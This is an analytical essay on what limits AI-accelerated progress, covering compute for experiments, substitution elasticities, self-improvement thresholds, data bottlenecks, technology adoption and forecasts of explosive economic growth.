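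Better software can also shorten the run, by making fuller use of the chips or reaching the same result with fewer calculations. Finding such improvements is a large part of AI research, and testing them takes up most of the computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

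### Testing an idea on a small model

Researchers usually try an idea on small models first. A run that needs a thousandth as much computation as the 29-day run would take 42 minutes on the same chips. They train models of several sizes with and without the change, then compare how much computation each version needs to reach the same performance.

Suppose a change saves 2% of the computing needed to train the smallest models, 4% for models trained with ten times as much computing, and 6% for those trained with a hundred times as much. If the trend continues through another 10,000-fold increase, the saving will be 14%. Someone who tested only the smallest models would probably have dropped the idea. But the trend might stop, and only a large run can show whether it does. Small runs are therefore like simulations of large ones, and they have a similar sim-to-real gap because their results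 may not carry over.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 experiment in which agents based on Claude looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The score was the share they closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

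Some ideas have the opposite problem and help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others, who estimate that better algorithms made training 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times as efficient for the largest. Over five years, those rates compound to about 8-fold for small models and 98-fold for the largest.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case:

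capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until T increases too. If capability worked this way, an AI that devised much better algorithms would still have to wait for more chips.

They also explain why the historical pattern might mislead. AI companies have been buying more chips every year, so they have had good reason to look for ideas that suit large runs. A company with a fixed supply of chips would look for ideas that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do. The historical pattern therefore doesn't show that there are no small-scale ideas left to find.

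### Can researchers' work replace computing power?

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far researchers' labour and computing power can substitute for each other. They collected figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, from how the companies' ratio of computing power to staff changed with relative prices:

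ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

K is the computing power used for research, H the number of staff, w the wage and r the price of computing. The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, is 2.58, which means one can easily replace the other.

They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments of nearly the same size as the company's largest models. The number of experiments a company can afford is

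E = x × K/T

T is again the computing power used for training, and x measures how much a researcher can learn from smaller runs. If runs a thousandth of the size predict the full-size result, x is 1,000. With E in place of K, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

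An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of computing falls to a tenth, and companies respond by using 380 times as much of it per researcher. They appear to substitute computing for researchers readily, with an elasticity of 2.58. Now suppose that training the largest models also takes 380 times as much computing as before. Each full-size experiment then costs 38 times as much, but each researcher still gets the same number of them. Measured in experiments, the elasticity is zero, because the higher price has not changed the number per researcher.

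The disagreement is therefore about what counts as an experiment. The higher estimate is the better guide if small runs remain informative however large the biggest models become, and the lower one is better if experiments have to grow with the models. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, which assumes that AI systems doing research would be no better than people at extrapolating from small runs. If they were better, x would rise and the same chips would allow more useful experiments.

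The data cannot settle this question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they used a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of full-size experiments stays constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the lower estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI instead estimates that OpenAI's experiments that year took nine times as much computing as its final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

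The higher estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 rather than above it, although within the margin of error.

Their model of progress shows why that line matters:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

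A is again the quality of the algorithms, F is the research effort that labour and computing produce together, and θ is a constant. φ measures whether improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ allows for the inefficiency of working in parallel. When σ is below 1, the supply of chips caps F. Runaway progress then requires φ to be above 1, and a fixed team of human researchers would eventually produce it too if φ were that high. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible. When σ is above 1, runaway progress requires only that φ + λ exceed 1, which they think is possible.

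The supply of AI chips is growing, but so far the largest training runs have grown faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and that training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If both rates continued, researchers worldwide could run fewer full-size experiments each year but far more small ones.

AI companies could measure σ more directly by running an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, perhaps with AI agents supplying the labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both. Some forecasts don't account for a shortage of computing power for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*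 (2026), for example, models how AI labour can replace human labour but explicitly excludes any such shortage.

### Would faster research keep getting faster?

Better AI can speed up AI research, which leads to still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would make progress accelerate by itself, with no growth in human staff or computing power. In their model, it does so when

return to research × research gain from better AI × AI gain from better algorithms > 1

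They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithms had been improving about as fast as research inputs had been growing, roughly threefold a year. For the last term they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Each 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms adds about 6.5 points. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that each extra point, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, has to make research about 15% more productive.

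Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a model from February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's research staff later estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, which is a gain of 9% for each of the 16 points (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). To reach the threshold, those 16 points would have had to make research about ten times as productive. Even the fourfold figure is probably too high, since it is the staff's own estimate and covers only the part of research that people do.

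But the threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. With that figure, their formula gives a higher return to research, 2.1, and a lower threshold, about 7%, which is less than the estimated gain. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but they think it is getting stronger.

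A faster loop might also stall if AI improved only some of the processes that training requires, because of Amdahl's law. Agents can also run out of easy improvements. In a test by the research organisation METR, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap gains at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, so another attempt might have gone further.

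The pace of progress alone is a poor guide to whether the loop of AI self-improvement sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows in a simple model that the loop can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate. Progress can also be fast when the loop isn't self-amplifying, for example because the company already had very productive researchers.

### A 52-fold gain on one task

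Anthropic gives each new Claude model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

The company's broader measures show much smaller gains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, reports no sustained doubling in the pace of development that the company could attribute to AI. It also says the model is far from being able to replace Anthropic's research scientists and engineers.

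| What Anthropic measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed of the training code after Claude's changes, April 2026 | About 52 times the original |
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level |
| Research staff's median estimate of their own output, March 2026 | About 4 times what it would be without AI |
| Pace of development attributable to AI, September 2026 | No sustained doubling |

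The system card also reports that outside tests gave consistent results. METR (2026) examined whether AI had dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic, or would do so with Opus 5.5. It had ten business days of access to test the model on five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text, so the check was not fully independent.

One reason for the gap is that the 52 measures how much faster a program ran, not how much faster Claude did the research. It also does not show how long a person would need to reach the same result, since later improvements may be much harder to find than the first fourfold gain.

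Even if Claude did such tasks 52 times as fast as a person, the overall speed-up would depend on their share of the work. Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of 1.11 times if they make up 10% of the work, and 1.96 times if they make up half. The code that trains a company's largest models may also have less room for improvement than the test code. Cunningham and colleagues note that a process running at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at best become twice as fast.

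Other parts of the work have not sped up as much. An experiment that an agent writes in minutes still has to wait for chips to run on, and Anthropic expects human review to become a bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. People still choose most of the research questions. In a comparison of 129 moments from research work, Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than the human researcher 64% of the time. But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher was about to take a detour, and another copy of Claude judged the answers.

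Some of the extra output is work that would not otherwise have been done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. This maintenance was useful, but the company would probably have left much of it undone without Claude, so it did not bring the next model four years closer.

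Measurement problems may also explain part of the gap, because Anthropic would have to separate AI's contribution from the effects of new staff, more chips and good human ideas. Its finding is also consistent with a large gain, since AI could have made development 1.8 times as fast without meeting the standard of a sustained doubling.

### Forethought's case that data will cause only a short delay

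AI research may also have to wait for data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves its own software without a large increase in chips. It distinguishes three kinds of shortage:

- quantity, when developers need more of the same kind of data
- quality, when they need examples of the same skills at a higher standard
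- coverage, when the data leaves out a skill altogether, such as operating a factory machine

Forethought expects the quantity of data to cause little trouble, because better software gets the same ability from less data and computing power, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments. It accepts that some algorithms work well only with larger training runs, which could stop the explosion, but it counts this as a shortage of computing power rather than data.

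Improving the quality of data is harder. Developers now do this partly by paying experts to demonstrate their work, or by turning existing software into exercises. Once AI is better than the best people, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist. It could do this by thinking for longer about each example, or by setting problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Forethought expects the need for better examples to slow progress but not stop it.

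The coverage problem comes from new techniques. Today's models learned about the transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that people wrote. If an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist. Adding one paper about it to the training data won't be enough, because current models need many varied examples to learn something well. The AI can generate those examples, but this takes time and computing power. Forethought calls this extra work a "paradigm tax" and expects it to disappear once AI learns from as few examples as people do.

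One commenter on the article doubted that the explosion could get that far, because good judgement about research has to keep up with new techniques, so an AI may need to learn efficiently before it can speed up research very much. In reply to a similar objection, Forethought says that AI could make up for inefficient learning with its speed, its numbers and constant checking, while people handle the tasks that have little data.

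Forethought also argues that these problems would not stop progress from accelerating, because they would lengthen every stage by about the same proportion. Suppose the first stage would have taken four months and the second stage one month. If each takes 50% longer, the first lasts six months and the second lasts six weeks, which is still about a quarter as long.

This depends on the delay shrinking along with the stages. Suppose each stage needs an extra two months for a training run or for collecting data. Stages of four months, one month and one week would become six months, three months and a little over two. Each would still be shorter than the last, but none could take less than two months. Forethought recognises part of this problem, and says that a very fast explosion would probably require companies to use less computing for training. Small runs would then have to be good enough.

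### Learning a job from recordings

For the wider economy, Forethought argues that learning algorithms transfer to new tasks much better than trained networks do. A network that has learned chess plays Go badly, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero can learn either game. Similarly, a physicist can't practise medicine without training, but could have learned it with the same brain. An AI might therefore use digital tasks to develop an efficient way of learning, then apply it to physical ones. Developers could test this in advance by checking whether a method designed for mathematics and programming also works on, say, accounting software and computer games.

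The argument is a good reply to the objection that skills learned in a data centre won't work outside it. It does not remove the need for local facts, and Forethought accepts that AI would still need data from each job. It proposes recording the screens and surroundings of 1,000 people in each job for four months:

1,000 people × 4 months = 4,000 months, or about 333 years

That is as much experience as eight people gain in 40-year careers. It would be plenty for a system that learned as efficiently as a person, but today's language models train on 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person processes in a lifetime. Each recording also covers only four months, and adding more people would not change that. If a manager's decision takes three years to succeed or fail, no single recording shows both the decision and its result.

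Forethought would be surprised if shortages of data made the software explosion take more than twice as long. This is a judgement rather than a calculation, and it covers only the explosion itself. Forethought thinks a shortage of data could significantly delay the earlier stage, in which AI first learns to do AI research as well as people do.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, expects most of the trouble at that earlier stage. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a July 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, he argues that AI research involves many skills that take real experience to learn, such as judging which ideas are promising, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters. Much of this knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done, so even a very efficient learner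 would have nothing to learn it from.

Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work. He thinks developers would first need months of recordings, their first attempt would fail, and they would then need more time to learn to use this kind of data. Such delays could add several years. But a software explosion does not require AI to make chips, so the example is more relevant to what would happen afterwards. His point about research judgement applies directly, and Forethought agrees that little data shows how good researchers choose their problems.

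Money may not remove the shortage quickly. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training exercises for AI companies, told Transformer that there are only so many experts in attacking AI systems to hire. His company needs them to teach models to resist attacks hidden in text. He also doubts that current methods can make good use of unedited recordings of experts at work. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, is more confident that the market will overcome the shortage, and AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

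Other sceptics doubt that practice in digital settings can replace much real data. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to need vast numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point to self-driving cars, which took decades to develop because safety limited how quickly each version could learn on the road. Their slow development is good evidence about the learning methods engineers had at the time, but Forethought's forecast depends on a better method that does not yet exist. Reed doubts that automated researchers would find such a method quickly, because he expects them to be worst at inventing new approaches.

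## How much do slow steps hold back progress overall?

Forecasts of AI's overall effect on progress differ enormously. In one recent model, average income in 2060 is only 13% above its present trend. In another, an automated economy doubles its output about once a year. Much of the difference comes from which steps each forecaster expects to stay slow, and for how long.

### Amodei's estimate for biology

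In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei estimates that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. Amodei, a former biologist and the chief executive of Anthropic, describes his predictions as guesses. The 5 to 10 years start once "powerful AI" exists, by which he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can direct people and laboratory equipment through a computer, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

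Even this system would run into limits. An air force that is out of planes gains little from another pilot, and a laboratory that is waiting for data may gain little from another clever scientist. Amodei lists five things that could limit the value of extra intelligence:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells, animals and people respond at their own pace
- missing data, as in particle physics, where theorists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them
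- complexity, since even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than today's computers
- human constraints, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials
- physical laws, such as the speed of light

He expects some of these limits to loosen over time. For example, an AI might invent a cell-culture test that replaces an animal test, or help build a bigger particle accelerator.

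Amodei's tenfold figure depends on his view that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. The same few people often make several such discoveries, sometimes on small budgets, which suggests to him that skill matters more than long experiments. Many of the discoveries are also independent of one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

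CRISPR is a good example of a discovery delayed by the lack of an idea. But Amodei picked his examples with hindsight, and he does not count discoveries delayed by the lack of an instrument or the need for a long study. People who make several discoveries may also have better laboratories than their colleagues.

Amodei is very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10. The second scenario is at least as fast on average, but it leaves time for experiments that have to happen in order. Suppose every major advance needs five rounds of experiments and each round takes a year. Even unlimited thinking could not produce an advance in the first year, but a thousand projects run in parallel could all finish in the fifth.

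Biology could therefore advance ten times as fast without every drug arriving ten times sooner. Amodei thinks a drug could take about a year to develop from start to finish if it works very well, as the COVID-19 vaccines did. However, the rapid spread of the disease also shortened the trials of those vaccines. A drug against ageing would need a reliable early measure of ageing, which nobody has yet.

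A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* considered this too cautious, because nobody can be confident that most of these bottlenecks are unavoidable. That is true, but finding and testing ways around them may take years.

### How quickly people adopt new technology

Biology may be a favourable case, since doctors generally use a new drug once it is approved. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think most uses of AI will spread far more slowly. In an April 2025 essay, they predicted that AI's effects on the economy and society would take decades.

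Narayanan's talk *AI as Normal Technology*, based on the essay, divides the process into stages. A large language model is an invention, and a code editor that uses it is a product. People then try the product on simple jobs, and only later change how they work to take full advantage of it. A review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, gives the example of a research tool for lawyers. A better model may make a better tool possible, but somebody has to build it and then persuade law firms to use it.

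The Berkman Klein Center's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) notes that Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories got most of the benefit in the 1920s, after their owners had replaced the central steam engine with small electric motors and rearranged the machines. Owners took this long because they had to wear out old equipment, put up new buildings and work out how to use them, not because any physical process took forty years.

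In their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor keep the main claim and apply it even to AI that improves itself. They argue that benefits and risks appear when people deploy a system, so faster development need not mean equally fast change. They also write that many of the limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the systems. But "should be" is a recommendation, and a company under pressure from competitors might drop the limits that slow it down.

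*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, objects that AI could have gradual effects at first without being like earlier technologies. The comparison with electricity has a weakness here, because a capable AI could rewrite a firm's software, draft its new procedures and train its staff, while an electric motor could not redesign a factory. But the firm's managers would still have to decide how much to trust the AI.

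### More code, but few more releases

Software is a good place to look for delays caused by people, because a finished program doesn't have to wait on slow physical processes and costs almost nothing to copy. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a May 2026 working paper by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, measured how much of the extra code written with AI's help ends up in products.

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, using records of when they used AI tools. They compared how developers' work changed after adopting a tool with the change among similar developers who had not adopted it (a matched event study). They counted commits, the sets of changes that programmers save to a project. Autocomplete tools raised commits by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with agents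 that work on their own.

Much of this gain disappeared before the software reached users. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that coding activity rose by up to 180%, but the number of projects rose by 50% and the number of releases by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps and no rise in total use.

The gap depends on the measure. LeadDev's *AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026) reports a 741% increase in code written and a 20% increase in releases. Commits range from trivial to large, so 180% more commits may represent less than 180% more useful work. Developers may also adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period, and matching can only partly correct for this.

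Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. As a rough illustration, suppose coding makes up half the cost of releasing a program. At that elasticity, 2.8 times as much coding raises releases by 24%. Unlimited coding raises them by only 26%, so nearly all the possible gain has already happened.

Somebody has to decide what to build, review the code, approve the release and find users, but these are not physical limits. AI could take over some of those jobs, and firms could reorganise the rest, so the elasticity may rise as they adapt. Total app use, which was flat, may be harder to change because people have only so many hours to spend on apps.

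### When a few tasks stay at human speed

Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the whole economy, with an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. In their March 2026 draft, they calculate what would happen if machines could do some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed. Output would grow by a factor of

(1 / share left)^(σ / (1 − σ))

Suppose tasks that account for 5% of today's spending stay at human speed, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.3. Perfect automation of the other 95% of the economy would then raise output only about 3.6-fold, because the gain is (1/0.05)^(σ/(1 − σ)), or about 20^0.43.

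| Share left at human speed | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 67% | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 5% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |
| 1% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1 million times |

The top row corresponds to automating all software, which makes up about 2% of American GDP. The second row corresponds to automating half of all paid work, roughly the share that people could do remotely on a computer. The middle column matches Amdahl's law.

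These figures assume that the number of people doing the remaining tasks stays fixed. In the 5% example, those tasks limit output, so if four times as many people did them, output would rise another fourfold, to about 14 times its present level. Workers who lost other jobs to machines could do this work, though some would need training first, such as an accountant who became an electrician.

The share of tasks left to people also shrinks over time. Jones and Tonetti simulate a loop in which automation produces more ideas and the ideas lead to more automation. In their first scenario, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, the gap they estimate for American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Until then, growth is almost the same whether people eventually hand over every task or keep 3% of them forever.

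In their second scenario, every machine improves as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Economic growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential tasks. No real economy could have infinite income, so the model must leave out some limit by then. The simulation also starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the American economy's recent rate.

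Both scenarios depend on rough measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks people had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half the rate ChatGPT gave, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They also relied partly on judgement to set people's improvement at 0.5% a year.

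Their historical results have been changing too. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) summarises a February talk in which they credited automation with around half of past growth. In the March draft, they calculate that if people had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in American business productivity since then would not have happened. The two figures may measure different things. Either way, past growth came largely from giving machines new tasks, which supports the view that improving machines at the tasks they already do is not enough.

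Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people must automate the vast majority of weak links before growth speeds up much. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) agrees that the gains will be modest in the medium term. But Jones warns that the same weak links could bring some risks sooner, since an attacker can do great harm by breaking one link. For example, a hacker could use AI against the financial system without automating the rest of the economy.

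Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of the framework but expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes. In the version of the model it discusses, the fastest scenario has growth of 13% in 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then. The model cannot rule this out, because it bases its pace of automation on the past, and AI that could learn most jobs at once would depart from that pattern.

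### Machines that build machines

So far, AI has had to work with the laboratories, factories and robots that already exist, but it could also help to build more. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the case that this would make the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. If AI can do the work of people, the labour force can grow as quickly as firms can build computers and robots, and a larger labour force can build more of them. They weighed nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found explosive growth plausible but far from certain.

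Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes three stages. In the first, AI tells human workers what to do, which Forethought thinks could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year, assuming that AI can do all mental work but physical technology is no better than today's. In the third, tiny machines build things on a very small scale. No one has built such machines, so any estimate of their speed is much more speculative.

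Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar figure from American industrial data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). His longer analysis, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses government tables showing what each of 398 industries buys from the others, what equipment it has and how fast that equipment wears out. From these he calculates the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. With free labour from AI and robots, output could double roughly every year. Data from other rich countries gave comparable results.

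A much simpler economy shows which assumptions matter. Suppose it has one kind of machine, and that each year the machines can make new ones worth 80% of their own value while 11% of the stock wears out. The stock grows at 0.80 − 0.11 = 0.69 a year, and the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate, or one year. The numbers are invented, and each of the other rows changes one assumption:

| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
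|---|---|---|
| Full use, all output reinvested, no building time | 0.69 | 1.0 year |
| Machines run half the time | 0.29 | 2.4 years |
| Owners reinvest a fifth of the output | 0.05 | 14 years |
| Each machine takes a year to build | 0.42 | 1.7 years |
| Each machine takes three years to build | 0.26 | 2.7 years |

Building time slows growth because the machines finished today come from the smaller stock that existed when work on them began. A real-world step can therefore slow an economy even when thought is unlimited and labour is free. In this example, though, the economy still grows far faster than any today, even with a three-year wait.

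Reinvestment makes the largest difference. People now consume most of what the economy produces. Binder accepts that the economy could not switch to maximum growth at once, because it makes too many consumer goods and too little metal and machinery. But if consumption stayed at today's level while output grew, the share of output left for reinvestment would rise each year.

Forethought's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (Moorhouse, 2026) presents annual doubling as holding even under heavy regulation. A forum user who reposted it commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is. The criticism is fair, since a maximum growth rate does not show that anyone would choose to grow that fast. It also does not show when AI and robots will be able to do every job in those 398 industries.

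### Can knowledge of the world grow exponentially?

More machines could also mean more experiments. Christoph Hartmann, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, argues in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* (2023) that this would not be enough. In his view, an AI that has learned everything people have written must produce new knowledge to keep improving, which means testing ideas in the world. Like Timothy B. Lee, he thinks simulation cannot replace these tests. He argues that exponential growth needs every input to keep up, so one slow input is enough to stop it.

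Hartmann argues that slow steps would still hold back an AI that made many copies of itself, each learning something different, because each copy would have to wait for its own actions and measurements. He adds that the copies would need a lot of resources.

One commenter answered that people learn from far less data than language models do, so better learning methods must be possible. Another agreed that growth would level off eventually but expected this to happen far above human ability. A third sided with Hartmann and asked how an AI could collect information at an ever-increasing speed. Binder's calculation suggests it could do this if the number of instruments, and of robots to run them, doubled every year. The number of measurements could then double too, until materials or energy ran short.

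Doubling the number of measurements would less than double what we could learn from them. For the biased coin, the number of tosses needed to detect the bias rises with the inverse square of its size. Ten years of annual doubling would allow 1,024 times as many tosses, enough to detect a bias 32 times smaller. The smallest detectable bias would still shrink exponentially, but at half the rate at which the number of tosses grows. Extra instruments would not make any single test shorter.

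Hartmann was probably wrong about how soon progress would flatten. He expected only small gains from more text, but Binder notes that by August 2026 AI systems had begun to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Mathematics needs no measurements, though, so these results do not address his point about sciences that do.

### Where the estimates part

The forecasts measure different things, which makes some of them look more opposed than they are:

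| Forecaster | Estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei (2024) | 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 years | Ideas limit most major discoveries |
| Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) | Decades for large effects on society | Organisations change slowly |
| Jones and Tonetti (2026), past pattern | Income 13% above trend in 2060 | Elasticity of 0.3, automation at the usual pace |
| Jones and Tonetti (2026), computer pattern | Growth near 10% a year in 2040 | All machines improve like computers |
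| Bayesian Investor (2026) | Growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 | Automation comes early |
| *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) | Tenfold output in a few years, then robots that double yearly | AI does all mental work |
| Binder (2026) | Output doubles about every year | No human labour, all output reinvested |

Amodei and Hartmann disagree about how easily reasoning can replace experiments. A few well-chosen experiments could produce a great deal of progress if most major discoveries resemble CRISPR, where the main clue was already in the literature. But if most resemble the discovery of a new particle, which physicists cannot make without a bigger accelerator, progress depends on building equipment. The answer probably varies by field, and Amodei's estimate covers only biology and neuroscience.

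Construction speed matters most in the second kind of field. Binder's annual doubling would relieve an instrument shortage within a few years, while an economy that reinvested as little as today's would take far longer. Forethought argues that a data shortage would delay AI research only briefly, but that argument concerns software rather than factories, so it does not settle how long an instrument shortage would last.

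Binder's numbers differ from Jones and Tonetti's, but growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines can do everything. They disagree about which tasks have to be automated first. Jones and Tonetti name several that people may go on doing for decades, including caring for a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building and playing professional sport. All of these count towards GDP, but robots could be built without most of them. The number of robots could therefore double every year while GDP grew much more slowly.
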